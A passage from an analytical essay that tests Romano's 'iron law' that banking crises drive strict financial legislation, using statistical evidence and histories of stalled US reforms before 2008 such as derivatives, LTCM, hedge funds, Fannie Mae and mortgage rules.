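| All other years, 1927–2010 | 63 | 12 | 15 | 0.24 |

### How much more often Congress acts

Romano's iron law is mainly a claim that a financial crisis is sufficient to make Congress legislate. She argues that nobody can predict when Congress will pass a banking law in calm times, so laws passed in calm years don't count against her. All three crises did lead to legislation, but that could easily be luck, because Congress passes banking laws fairly often anyway. Outside the crisis windows, it passed at least one banking law in 19% of years. At that rate, a seven-year window would contain a law 77% of the time, a ten-year window 88%, and the full six-year window for the last crisis (2007 to 2012) 72%. All three windows would contain a law about half the time even if crises had no effect on Congress.

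Romano first uses a runs test, which checks whether events occur in a random order. A run is an unbroken series of years that all have a law or all lack one, so laws that bunch together produce few runs. She tested the two groups of laws separately. The crisis-driven laws were much more bunched than chance would normally allow, with a z-statistic of −4.06 (anything beyond about 2 in either direction is unusual). The other laws were not bunched, with a z-statistic of 0.65. She concludes that crises and important banking laws are associated, but she does not claim that the test proves a causal link.

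The crisis laws look bunched largely because of how they are defined. A law can count as crisis-driven only if it falls in one of three blocks of years, so these laws would look bunched however Congress behaved. Banking laws signed by either President Bush would look bunched for the same reason, since the two held office for only 12 of the 84 years. The bunching disappears when all 25 laws are counted together. Congress passed them in 22 of the 84 years, and the years with and without a law form 33 runs, compared with an average of 33.5 if the order were random.

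However, a runs test only compares neighbouring years, so it can miss a difference in rates between longer periods. Romano's other check is better suited to finding such a difference. She pooled all the laws and fitted a logit model to estimate how the odds of an important banking law in a given year differ when that year falls in a crisis window. She reports a coefficient of 1.35, which is statistically significant at the 5% level.

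A logit coefficient is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio, so a coefficient of 1.35 corresponds to an odds ratio of e^1.35, or about 3.9. The counts in the table give the same result. The crisis windows had 10 years with a law and 11 without, and the other years had 12 with and 51 without, so the odds ratio is 10/11 divided by 12/51, or 3.86. Because the model has only one yes-or-no condition, it contains no more information than those four counts.

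Congress passed at least one law in 48% of crisis-window years and 19% of calm years, so a law was 2.5 times as likely in a crisis-window year. The odds ratio of 3.9 is larger because it compares odds rather than probabilities. Counting laws instead of years lowers the ratio to exactly two, because Congress passed two laws in each of three calm years. It passed 10 laws in 21 crisis-window years and 15 in 63 calm years. At the calm-year rate, it would have passed five laws in the crisis windows, so the whole effect is five extra laws in 84 years.

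The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 1.3 to 11. Romano finds a similar odds ratio, about 4.2, for the longer period from 1915 to 2015, but that period adds no laws. Much of the effect comes from the savings and loan crisis, which accounts for six of the ten crisis laws. Without that window, the odds ratio falls to 2.4, which could easily be due to chance.

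In *Discussion of "Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?"*, the Berkeley economist Trebbi (2024) accepts that regulation follows crises but doubts that three banking crises can support a general law. He asks why the law should apply only to banking crises. A standard dataset that also includes currency and inflation crises has 12 episodes between 1915 and 2016, covering about a third of those years. When crises are that common, it is hard to tell which one a statute responded to. Romano leaves out currency and inflation crises partly for practical reasons, but she also argues that banking crises do unusually lasting damage.

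The dates of the crises matter as well. Romano's sources start the savings and loan crisis in 1984, some years after the lenders began to fail. Starting it in 1980 would add laws from 1980 and 1982, which both loosened limits on what these lenders could pay depositors and what kinds of loans they could make. There would then be 12 laws in 25 crisis years and 13 in the other 59 years. The link between crises and laws would look slightly stronger, but the link with *strict* laws would look weaker.

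### Whether the crisis laws were stricter

The 15 laws passed in calm years show that Congress does not need a crisis to pass a banking law of some kind. But the post-2008 reforms were strict, so it is more useful to compare only laws that tightened the rules.

Following earlier research, Romano measured strictness by counting the words "shall," "must," "may not," "prohibited" and "required," which she treated as signs that a law restricts what firms can do. Crisis-driven laws contain 1,220 of these words on average, compared with 339 in the other laws. Crisis-driven laws also contain almost three times as many conditional words, such as "if," "unless" and "except," which she uses to measure complexity. Both differences remain statistically significant when she allows for a change in drafting habits over time.

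One very long law could greatly raise the average for ten laws. Romano notes elsewhere that Dodd-Frank runs to 848 pages and the Banking Act of 1933 to 37. But for the other nine crisis laws to average only 339 restrictive words, Dodd-Frank would have to contain more than 9,000 restrictive words, or about eleven a page. That seems too many, so Dodd-Frank probably accounts for some of the gap but not all of it.

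A more serious problem is that word counts do not distinguish stricter rules from looser ones. A law that lifts a restriction may need pages of conditions. Trebbi gives the example of the American oil and gas industry, which a 2005 energy law partly deregulated and President Obama regulated again after the 2010 BP oil spill. An index that Trebbi and two colleagues built from compliance costs shows the difference, but a word-based index does not. The two measures agree in some cases, such as hospitals after the 2010 health care reform. Romano acknowledges the weakness but replies that word counts and a compliance-cost index tend to move together, and that nobody can extend the cost index back to the earlier decades because the employment data behind it have changed.

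The alternative is to look at what the laws did. Judged by main purpose, four of the 15 calm-year laws clearly tightened the rules:

- the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956;
- a 1966 law that gave bank regulators stronger enforcement powers;
- a 1978 law that brought foreign banks in the United States under federal rules;
- another 1978 law, which limited loans to bank insiders.

Most of the others loosened rules or dealt with matters such as deposit insurance and the electronic processing of cheques. A few were mixed, such as one of the two laws from 1994, which eased regulation of banks and also set new limits on high-cost home loans.

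Not all of the crisis laws tightened the rules either. The 1987 law mainly refinanced the fund that insured savings and loans, the 1993 law paid for closing failed ones, and the October 2008 law was the $700 billion rescue. That leaves about seven that did tighten the rules. By this rough count, Congress tightened banking law seven times in 21 crisis-window years and four times in the 63 other years, which makes tightening about five times as frequent per year in the crisis windows. Reclassifying one or two laws would narrow the gap but not close it.

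So crises appear to matter more for strict laws than for banking laws in general, but four of the eleven strict laws passed without one. The latest of the four passed in 1978, and each dealt with only one kind of firm or one kind of power. No law on Romano's list that tightened the rules across most of the financial system passed without a crisis.

Regulators can also write stricter rules without a new law from Congress, under powers they already have. Romano therefore counted the same restrictive words in the federal banking regulations. The total rose from 363 at the start of the Great Depression to 29,288 at the start of the 2007–09 crisis. It grew by 12% a year between 1929 and 1937 and by 11% a year between 2007 and 2012. But it also grew by 10% a year between 1961 and 1976, when the United States had no banking crisis and Congress passed only one of the 25 laws. Romano links that growth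 to the general expansion of federal regulation that began under President Johnson.

She argues that crises still had a larger effect after accounting for the long upward trend. In her regressions, the volume of regulation was above trend in the crisis periods and below it between 1961 and 1976. But her main regressions use a straight line for the trend, while the total grew slowly at first and then much faster, so a period of rapid growth from a small base can easily fall below the line. When she allowed the trend to curve, the estimate for 1961 to 1976 stayed negative but was not always significant. Her yearly growth rates suggest that regulators can expand the rules in calm times almost as fast as after a severe crisis.

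Romano also found that restrictive words in the regulations increased by 17% in the year after a crisis-driven law and by 3% in the year after any other law. This comparison used only 17 laws, because she dropped those that came too close together to separate their effects. The result also depended on the method. When she compared averages, the difference was significant for growth rates but not for the number of words added. Her regressions showed the reverse, and she says she cannot explain why.

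Romano thinks the same counts contradict Coffee's sine curve of reform and erosion. The volume of banking regulation fell only briefly, most noticeably in the late 1990s, and passed its earlier peak within three years of the low point. However, a regulator can weaken a rule by adding exceptions or not enforcing it, without reducing the number of restrictive words.

### A different list of laws

All these results depend on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's opinion of which laws matter. In *Financial Crises and Legislation*, Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge (2022) instead ranked laws using a method based on citations, much as search engines rank web pages by the links that point to them. They tested the claim that Congress passes major financial laws only when crises arise, which they say nobody had checked with data. They found that the claim fits securities laws well but banking laws much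 less well, and they advise banking reformers not to wait for a crisis.

The result for securities fits Banner's history of crashes and securities regulation. Dodd-Frank covers both banking and securities markets, so neither half of the finding applies neatly to it. Romano considers their list unsuitable for testing the iron law. She prefers the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's list because it was compiled in hindsight and includes more banking laws than the alternatives do.

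Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge disagree with Romano less than it seems, because they test different claims. They test whether major laws come *only* after crises, while she tests whether crises always bring laws and whether those laws are stricter. Of the 25 laws on her own list, 15 passed in calm years, which supports their conclusion about banking.

### Crisis or party control

The savings and loan crisis is a puzzle for Romano. It produced more laws than the other two crises combined, but restrictive words in the banking regulations grew by only 2.4% a year between 1984 and 1995. More than 2,000 institutions failed, compared with fewer than 500 in the 2007–09 crisis. But the failures were concentrated in the Southwest and Northeast, and the recession during those years lasted only eight months, compared with 18 in the later crisis and 43 in the Depression.

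Party control also differed: Democrats held the presidency and Congress when the Depression laws and Dodd-Frank passed, while all but the last of the savings and loan laws passed under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. Romano considers party control a plausible but incomplete explanation. Democrats also held the presidency and Congress in some calm periods, including 1950–52 and 1994–95, and by most of her measures banking regulations shrank in those years. She suggests that regulation may grow most when a crisis and Democratic control coincide.

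In a later paper, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano found that crisis laws tend to come from Congresses with more liberal members, and from House majorities large and united enough to make major changes without the other party. The House often passed these laws under restrictive rules, which let the majority's leaders block votes on amendments. Many of the bills never had a legislative hearing. Laws passed in calm years usually reached the House floor under open rules or by unanimous agreement.

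The effect of a crisis is hard to separate from the effect of party control. Democrats held the House when Congress passed all ten crisis laws, but only nine of the 15 others. Republicans controlled the House during a crisis window only at the start of the Depression, before Congress had passed any of these laws. The US record therefore has almost no evidence of how a Republican House would respond to a banking crisis over several years.

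More data would not fully solve the problem, because a crisis can change which party holds power, as it may have done in 1932 and 2008. A comparison that held party control constant would then miss some of the crisis's effect.

Romano also found that the media covered banking more, and Congress was more active on the subject, before crisis laws than before other laws. This is what one would expect if crises work by drawing attention. The use of unanimous agreement to bring calm-year bills to the floor suggests that few members wanted to fight them, which supports Wall's argument that opponents can usually stop a strict law in ordinary times.

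### Evidence from other countries

Comparisons across countries include hundreds of crises instead of three. *Financial Crises and Liberalization* (Saka, Campos and colleagues, 2019) covers 94 countries between 1973 and 2015. It uses scores from 0 to 1 for seven areas of financial policy, including controls on lending and interest rates, barriers to new banks, state ownership of banks, and bank supervision. A higher score means less government control. The paper compares each country's scores in the five years from the start of a crisis with those in the five years before, after allowing for the country's long-term trend and for worldwide changes in each year.

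Governments tightened control slightly after crises. The average score, which is 0.58 across the sample, fell by about 0.02 after a banking crisis, 0.04 after a currency crisis and 0.06 after a government defaulted on its debt. About three years after a banking crisis, governments began to loosen control again, and within five or six years they had caught up with countries that had not had a crisis.

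Much of the change consisted of emergency measures. State ownership increased most, probably because governments had taken over failing banks, which they later sold. Governments also restricted lending and the movement of money across borders. Saka and colleagues found no significant tightening of bank supervision, the area closest to Dodd-Frank and Basel III, and they found weak signs that governments relaxed it some years later. In the European Union, they found no clear effect of crises in any area, although that sample included only 30 banking crises.

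In *Policies in Hard Times*, Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021) studied 70 countries between 1973 and 2006 and found that crises tend to set back market-oriented reforms, contrary to the common belief that crises help governments push them through. In the five years from the start of a crisis, the score for market-oriented reform in banking was 0.036 lower than it would otherwise have been, a difference of about 8% of the average score.

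The effect came from autocracies, where the banking score fell by 0.077. Gokmen and colleagues suggest that rulers who feared losing power were trying to please important business interests. In democracies the score fell by 0.019, which is not statistically different from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.04 to a very small rise, so a modest effect is still possible. The comparison is also fairly crude, because more than half of the observations fall within five years of the start of some crisis.

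Gokmen and colleagues relate the result for democracies to earlier work by Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi, who found that voters move towards the extremes after a financial crisis and that the resulting deadlock can block reform. If so, a crisis can make a law harder to pass even as it increases demand for one. The large Democratic majorities of 1933 and 2009 may have been unusual in avoiding this deadlock.

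Saka and colleagues count stricter bank supervision as less liberalisation, while Gokmen and colleagues count better supervision, including the adoption of the Basel capital standards, as more reform. A country that responded to a crisis only by supervising its banks more strictly would therefore score lower in the first study and higher in the second. Neither overall score is a good measure of reforms like those of 2010, which kept banks in private hands and made them hold more capital. The second study also ends before the 2007–09 crisis.

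A 2018 study for the International Monetary Fund by the economist Jihad Dagher examined ten well-known crises that followed booms in lending or share prices. According to Gokmen and colleagues' summary, regulation tended to loosen during the boom and tighten after the crash, and politics may explain why governments kept adopting such badly timed policies. The case histories show the direction of policy more clearly than an average score can. But Dagher chose the cases because they ended in a crisis, so they cannot include a country that tightened its rules during a boom and avoided a crisis.

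The two panel studies have a related limit because they start from crises and measure what governments did next. This tests whether a crisis is enough to produce reform, and on average it is not, at least for lasting reform of bank supervision. To test whether strict reform needs a crisis, researchers would have to start from strict reforms in many countries and count how many had no crisis before them.

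## Reform proposals that stalled in the United States before 2007

By 2007, people had proposed versions of most of the main parts of Dodd-Frank. One of these proposals had become law and another had taken effect until a court struck it down, but some had appeared only in a book or an article. The absence of a crisis helps explain why so many stalled, but it is rarely the whole explanation. Often the officials who would have had to act thought the reform was a mistake. In other cases, supporters of reform could not agree on how strict it should be.

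| Part of Dodd-Frank | Nearest predecessor | Furthest stage before the crisis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing and reporting of over-the-counter derivatives | Questions from the futures regulator, 1998 | Public comment | Other regulators, then Congress |
| Fed supervision of large firms that are not banks | Proposals by Congress's auditors, 1994 and 1999 | Advice to Congress | Faith in voluntary standards |
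| Registration of hedge fund advisers | A federal rule of 2004 | In force for under five months | An appeals court |
| National mortgage standards | Two House bills of 2005 | Introduced | A dispute over state laws |
| Consumer bureau | An article by Elizabeth Warren, 2007 | Published | The crisis began within months |
| Orderly liquidation and limits on bailouts | A book by Gary Stern and Ron Feldman, 2004 | Published | A belief that earlier law had solved the problem |
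| Stricter rules for credit rating agencies | A law of 2006 | Enacted | None, but the law was mild |

The table omits Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because Dodd-Frank did not reform them. However, the House passed a bill in 2005 to regulate them more strictly.

### Derivatives before the summer of 1998

In May 1994 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, warned that the failure of one large derivatives dealer could spread to others. Its head, Bowsher (1994), told a House subcommittee in *Financial Derivatives* that 15 dealers with extensive links to one another handled much of the US over-the-counter market. If one of them collapsed, insured banks could suffer and taxpayers might have to pay for a rescue. Derivatives business was growing fastest at insurance companies, where it doubled between 1990 and 1992. The insurers' derivatives affiliates,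 the part of the market where AIG later got into trouble, had no federal oversight.

The report behind this testimony, GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994), urged Congress to require federal regulation of every major dealer, modernise the whole system of financial regulation, and hold hearings on financial stability at least once a year. Members of Congress introduced several derivatives bills that year, but neither chamber passed one.

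GAO publishes a note on what became of each recommendation. In the note on regulating dealers, GAO explains that voluntary action by the industry, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe," had removed the urgency for Congress to act. That action came in March 1995, when the six largest dealers among securities firms agreed to measure their risks with their own models, have the models checked independently, and share the results with regulators. The note is unusually direct evidence that the lack of a crisis mattered, but it also suggests that Congress might have felt more pressure if the industry had offered nothing.

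Derivatives caused many smaller disasters before 2007. About 120 banks put together more than $2 billion to help a German company with derivatives losses. In December 1994 Orange County, California, went bankrupt after similar losses, and Procter & Gamble accused its bank of fraud in selling it derivatives. By 1997 GAO had counted 360 substantial losses among derivatives users. None of these cases showed that the whole market was dangerous. They hurt particular customers, and it was easy to blame a dishonest salesman or a careless treasurer.

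The next attempt came from Brooksley Born, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures exchanges. The market had grown quickly since the GAO report. Its notional amount, the sum used to calculate payments on the contracts, rose from $47.5 trillion in March 1995 to $69.9 trillion in June 1998, according to GAO. The money at risk was perhaps 3% of the notional amount.

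In May 1998 the CFTC published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a "concept release," or list of questions for public comment. The commission asked whether dealers should have to register, hold minimum capital, keep certain records and report their trades, and how clearing houses for these contracts should work. Dodd-Frank later dealt with most of these subjects. But the release proposed no rules. The commission wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind," that it might loosen some restrictions, and that any new ones would apply only to future contracts.

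The reaction was fierce because the legal status of swaps had long been uncertain. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, futures contracts generally had to trade on an exchange regulated by the CFTC, unless the CFTC exempted them. Most over-the-counter derivatives were swaps, in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. Swaps serve much the same purpose as futures, and Jickling (2003), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, writes in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* that a plain reading of the act seemed to cover them. If a court had ruled that swaps were illegal futures, trillions of dollars of contracts might have become unenforceable. The CFTC had exempted most swaps in 1993, and dealers relied on that exemption. The commission implied that swaps fell under its authority merely by asking whether to change the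 exemption.

Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), objected the same day. They questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and warned that the questions in its release could increase legal uncertainty. Within weeks the Treasury had drafted a bill that, according to its own *Section-by-Section Analysis*, was meant to prevent the CFTC from acting on the release. The bill would have barred the CFTC from restricting swaps until Congress next renewed the agency's funding authority, while a committee of regulators studied the market.

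That committee was the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the CFTC. President Reagan set it up in 1988, after the stock market crash of October 1987. Judged by its membership, it was the closest predecessor of Dodd-Frank's Financial Stability Oversight Council, but it had no legal powers over firms. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998), Born complained to a Senate committee that the Working Group also had no budget, no staff and little expertise in regulating derivatives. She warned that the Treasury's bill would stop the CFTC from acting even in an emergency. She also quoted Greenspan's remark in May that nobody would know how vulnerable the market was until it had been "really tested."

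Rivalry between agencies contributed to the opposition. According to InvestmentNews, Jim Leach, the Republican chairman of the House Banking Committee, argued that the other regulators knew financial markets better than the CFTC did. Another reason was that Rubin and Greenspan believed the banks and companies trading swaps could look after themselves, and both parties supported them.

### Long-Term Capital Management

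Eight weeks after Born's Senate testimony, the Connecticut hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) came close to causing the kind of crisis that she and GAO had described. Hedge funds are private investment pools for institutions and wealthy people, and they are exempt from most of the rules for mutual funds. LTCM bet that the prices of similar bonds would return to their usual relationship. The profit on each bet was small, so the fund borrowed heavily to increase it. *Hedge Funds* (Jickling 2006) estimates that LTCM held $80–100 billion of securities on capital of $3–4 billion, plus a very large amount of derivatives.

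When Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, investors around the world rushed into the safest bonds, and the prices that LTCM expected to converge moved further apart. The fund lost almost $2 billion that month, about half its capital. If it had failed, its creditors would have tried to sell the same assets at once in a falling market, which could have damaged firms that had never dealt with LTCM. In late September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's main creditors together. They put in $3.6 billion and took 90% of the fund, and the government did not spend any money.

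The visible near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management occurred in exactly the area where reformers had been asking for new powers, but the first law to follow reduced a regulator's powers. In October 1998, four weeks after the fund's rescue, Congress included a version of the Treasury's moratorium in a large spending law. The moratorium barred the CFTC from issuing new restrictions on swaps until the end of March 1999.

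The regulators' report, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), found that many of the firms that lent to LTCM or traded with it had set no meaningful limits on how much they could lose. Nine years before Lehman failed, it also pointed out that a firm has good reason to protect itself but no reason to reduce the danger it poses to everyone else. This is the standard economic case for macroprudential regulation.

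The Working Group's recommendations were much milder than its diagnosis. It wanted large hedge funds to publish more information about their risks, and public companies to disclose how much they stood to lose if heavily indebted financial firms failed. It also asked Congress to let the SEC, the CFTC and the Treasury collect information from the unregulated affiliates of securities and futures firms and inspect their records. It considered supervising each securities firm together with all its affiliates, regulating hedge funds directly, and regulating derivatives dealers that had no federal supervisor, but it recommended none of these stronger measures "at this time," partly because firms might move offshore. Born signed the report along with Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt.

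Later that year, GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) went further, advising Congress to consider giving the SEC and the CFTC authority to examine those affiliates, set capital standards for them and punish violations. It also advised the regulators to find better ways to assess risks that cross industries. GAO's follow-up notes mark both proposals as implemented, but only because of the 2008 crisis. By then the largest investment banks had failed, merged or become bank holding companies, and Dodd-Frank had put the Fed in charge of supervising other systemically important firms. The council that GAO counts as fulfilling its advice to the regulators began meeting in autumn 2010, eleven years after the report.

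The hedge fund disclosure proposal got a little further. In September 1999 Richard Baker, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a bill requiring large funds to make quarterly disclosures. According to American Banker's *In Brief*, it covered funds with more than $3 billion of capital, more than $20 billion of assets, or assets worth more than ten times their capital. The Treasury supported the bill but opposed regulating the funds directly, arguing that lenders might become less careful if they thought officials were watching a fund for them. Some firms worried about revealing their trading strategies, and Baker amended the bill to reassure them. The House Committee on Banking and Financial Services' *Markups* records that his subcommittee approved it by voice vote on 16 March 2000. ProPublica's *H.R.2924* lists no major action after that date.

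The bill did not reach the full committee, even though it had a Republican sponsor in a Republican House, had the support of a Democratic administration, and followed a recent near-disaster. Party control cannot explain this, and neither can rivalry between agencies, since the regulators had agreed on the idea. Supporters had little leverage over Congress because no bank had failed, few voters had lost anything, and the stock market had soared since the rescue. Opponents could even cite the rescue as proof that the existing arrangements worked, much as the nuclear industry did with Three Mile Island.

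Banks tightened their terms for hedge funds at the end of 1998 but had begun to loosen them by April 1999. The Working Group noted the change and remarked that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time."

LTCM's near-collapse in 1998 is good evidence that a shock of that size was not enough to change the law. It is weaker evidence that reformers lacked only a bigger shock, because the people best placed to ask for strong powers did not want them. A bigger shock could still have worked by changing their minds. In October 2008 Greenspan told Congress that people who had trusted lenders to protect their own shareholders, himself included, were in "a state of shocked disbelief." The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Special Report on Regulatory Reform* (2009) quotes this remark and lists LTCM as the second of three warnings the country received before 2007, between the savings and loan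 crisis and the accounting scandals of 2002. Accounts of reform as a contest between the public and the financial industry tend to miss that a crisis can change regulators' minds. In 1998 most senior regulators already agreed with the industry, so it hardly needed to defeat them.

### The derivatives law of 2000

Born left office in 1999. That November the Working Group unanimously recommended that Congress exclude most swaps between sophisticated parties from the Commodity Exchange Act. Jickling calls the agreement remarkable, given how long these agencies had quarrelled over jurisdiction.

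Congress largely followed the advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. The House passed the bill by 377 to 4 on 19 October 2000, according to Voteview's *106th Congress > House > Vote 1146*. The next day the CFTC announced that it "strongly supports" the bill, in the *Statement of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission on Passage of HR 4541* (2000). The bill then stalled in the Senate over worries that it did not do enough to protect banks' swaps from the CFTC, according to American Banker's *Legislative Update*. That objection shows how little support there was for Born's approach. Negotiators rewrote the bill and attached it to a spending bill, which President Clinton signed on 21 December.

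The act exempted swaps based on interest rates, currencies and other financial measures from CFTC regulation if the parties were financial institutions, large businesses or other approved participants. These included credit default swaps, which later brought down AIG. The SEC could pursue fraud in swaps based on securities but could not regulate them more broadly. The act also allowed clearing houses to handle swaps, which the 1993 exemption had not. But clearing was optional, and two years later it had made little difference to how the market worked. In 2010 Congress made clearing compulsory for many swaps.

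In *The Myth of Financial Market Deregulation*, Norbert Michel (2016) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, disputes the common view that this was deregulation. He points out that the CFTC had not been regulating these swaps before 2000. Interest rate and currency swaps made up more than 80% of the market, and bank regulators already supervised the large banks that used them and required those banks to hold capital against them. Even AIG had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision.

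This fairly corrects the idea that Congress abolished a working system of rules, but it does not show that the existing supervision was adequate. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which mainly dealt with savings and loans, was responsible for AIG because AIG owned a small savings bank. The agency did not make AIG hold enough collateral or capital to pay what it owed on its swaps. The law did, however, make new rules harder to adopt. Before December 2000 the CFTC could have tightened its exemption by itself, but afterward reform needed another act of Congress.

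The derivatives proposals would probably have failed again in 2005 or 2006 without a large shock. They had lost by 373 votes in the House, the regulators had turned against them, and the industry was prospering. But nobody offered a detailed plan with Treasury backing in these years, and Born's release proposed so little that its defeat is an uncertain guide to how such a plan would have fared.

### The hedge fund rule that lost in court

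After Baker's bill died, the SEC tried to regulate hedge funds with its existing powers. Funds were multiplying, and some had begun accepting investments as small as $10,000. In October 2004 the commission voted 3–2 to make hedge fund advisers register, which would bring them under routine inspection. The Republican chairman, William Donaldson, voted with the two Democrats against the other two Republicans.

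Opponents of the rule argued that hedge fund investors were rich enough to know the risks, that the SEC could already prosecute fraud, and that fears for the wider financial system were exaggerated. Jickling observes that another LTCM remained possible even with the rule, because the SEC said it had no interest in limiting how much funds borrowed or what they traded.

The rule took effect in February 2006 and lasted until 23 June, when a federal appeals court threw it out. The law exempted advisers with fewer than 15 clients. The SEC had traditionally counted each fund as one client, so an adviser with hundreds of investors could stay exempt. The new rule counted the investors instead. The court held that an investor in a fund is not a client of the fund's adviser and called the SEC's reading arbitrary.

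A short amendment could have restored the SEC's authority to require hedge fund advisers to register. One House bill proposed this, but in September 2006 the House passed a different bill, which only asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets to study hedge funds again. In 2010 Dodd-Frank abolished the exemption from registration and required most large hedge fund advisers to register.

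Of the reforms in the table, this is the one most likely not to have needed a crisis. A regulator adopted it in a calm year under a Republican president, and many advisers had already registered. It failed in court because of a weak legal argument, and it might have survived with a slightly different statute or different judges. That fits Conti-Brown and Feinstein's emphasis on accidents better than Coffee's theory that the industry always wins in quiet times. But once the reform had failed, Congress saw no urgent reason to save it.

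### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had borrowed cheaply for years because investors assumed the government would rescue them. They used the money to buy huge mortgage portfolios and kept very little capital. Their regulator depended on Congress for its annual budget and had no power to wind up either company if it became insolvent. Even Greenspan, who saw little need to regulate derivatives, repeatedly warned Congress that these portfolios endangered the financial system.

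Two accounting scandals then gave reformers an opening. Freddie Mac admitted in 2003 that it had misstated its earnings by billions of dollars, and in 2004 the companies' regulator accused Fannie Mae of manipulating its accounts. Bills to create a stronger regulator advanced in both chambers of Congress in 2005.

Baker also sponsored the House bill. It would have created a fund for affordable housing and a new regulator with more control over the companies' capital and the power to close them. The House passed it 331 to 90 on 26 October 2005. The Bush administration opposed it as too weak, mainly because it did not force the companies to shrink their portfolios.

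The Senate bill would have done that. The Banking Committee approved it on 28 July 2005 by 11 votes to 9. All the Republicans voted for it and all the Democrats against, because Democrats feared that shrinking the portfolios would make home loans more expensive. Republicans had 55 seats, five short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and the bill never came to a vote of the full Senate. The companies lobbied hard against it. The Associated Press reported in 2008 that Freddie Mac had secretly paid a Republican consulting firm to campaign in the home states of Republican senators.

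Large majorities wanted some reform but disagreed on which. The House bill could probably have become law if the administration had settled for half of what it wanted. Stronger regulation might then have come two or three years before the crisis, although neither bill could have undone the loans already made. Congress passed such a law in July 2008, after the crisis had begun but before the collapse.

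Reform came close in a calm year, so serious progress did not require a crisis. But it took mounting losses to make the two camps settle. The accounting scandals had not been enough, although they were unexpected, much discussed and directly relevant.

### Mortgages and a consumer agency

Predatory lending was already a political issue in the 1990s. Some lenders sold elderly and poor homeowners loans they could not repay, collected high fees, and took the house when the borrower defaulted. In 1994 Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act, which limited the terms of very expensive loans. It covered only a small share of the riskier mortgages lenders sold over the next decade. However, another clause required the Fed to prohibit any mortgage lending practice it found unfair or deceptive.

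The Fed could have set national mortgage standards at any time after 1994 without a new law. It widened the definition of expensive loans in 2001 but did not use its broader power to set rules for the whole market until the summer of 2008. Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, said in 2007 that around 2000 he had privately urged Greenspan to send examiners into the lending companies owned by bank groups. Greenspan opposed the idea because he thought that inspecting so many lenders would be very difficult and that heavier regulation might cut off credit to people who deserved it.

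A committee chairman or industry lobby could have complained about a Fed rule but could not have vetoed it. The Fed did not use its power to issue one because its leaders expected regulation to do more harm than good. Mortgage losses eventually changed that judgement, though different leaders might have reached another conclusion years earlier.

North Carolina passed a strict law against predatory lending in 1999, and many other states followed. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks declared that most of these state laws did not apply to the banks it supervised. Lenders asked Congress for a single national standard, and in 2005 Bob Ney, an Ohio Republican, and Paul Kanjorski, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced a bill that would have set one and overridden stricter state laws. Brad Miller and Mel Watt, Democrats from North Carolina, introduced a rival bill that resembled their own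 state's law and would have let other states go further. Consumer groups refused to give up the state laws, lenders wouldn't accept strict federal rules on top of them, and neither bill reached a vote in the House.

Party control mattered more for mortgage reform than for derivatives reform. Republicans decided which bills the House considered, and most preferred the lenders' version. The House passed a mortgage bill in November 2007, after Democrats had won control and the crisis had begun, so it is hard to say which of the two led to its passage.

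The Congressional Oversight Panel later wrote that "even the most minimal consumer protection laws" would have stopped the bad loans at their source. That is too strong, since the 1994 law was minimal and did not stop them. The panel also had an interest in the argument, since its chair, Elizabeth Warren, had proposed a federal agency for consumer finance two years earlier.

Elizabeth Warren proposed a single Financial Product Safety Commission in "Unsafe at Any Rate," an article in the summer 2007 issue of the journal *Democracy*. The commission would cover consumer loans regardless of who sold them. Warren pointed out that a family could easily take out a mortgage with a one-in-five chance of putting them out of their home, but could not buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of bursting into flames. She attributed the difference to the government commission that checked the safety of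 toasters. Several agencies shared responsibility for consumer loans, so a lender could often choose a more lenient regulator.

This proposal came too late to show whether it would have stalled without a crisis. Subprime lenders were already going bankrupt when the article appeared, and the wider crisis began in August. The idea was ready when the policy window opened, and Warren had become one of its best-known policy entrepreneurs. But before 2007 it had no bill, hearing or organised support, so little suggests that Congress would have taken it up soon without a crisis.

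### Banks too big to fail

In 2004 Gary Stern, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and his colleague Ron Feldman published *Too Big to Fail*. They argued that large banks' creditors expected the government to rescue them and therefore did not watch how much risk the banks took. Nobody would believe a promise never to rescue a bank, they argued, because in an emergency officials would compare the cost of a rescue with the damage from a collapse and choose the rescue. Reducing the damage in advance would make the promise credible. Stern and Feldman wanted regulators to rehearse the failure of a large bank, protect the payment systems that other banks depend on, and make sure that some creditors would lose money.

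Dodd-Frank's living wills and orderly liquidation follow similar reasoning. The book did not lead to legislation, partly because many economists thought Congress had already dealt with the problem. A 1991 law required regulators to close failing banks at the lowest cost, unless the Treasury and large majorities of two agency boards agreed that this would endanger the financial system. In a 2006 review, the economist Frederic Mishkin praised the book but argued that it exaggerated the remaining danger.

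Mishkin was difficult to refute at the time because no very large American bank had come close to failing since 1991, so that year's law against bailouts had not been tested. The law also applied only to insured banks, so it would have been of no use with Lehman or AIG.

Nobody in Congress took up Stern and Feldman's cause, so bankers did not have to defeat it. It is a clear example of what Coffee calls a "political orphan". People who lose their homes or savings can complain to a congressman, but people who might be harmed by a future bank failure are hard to organise.

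### Reforms that passed in the same years

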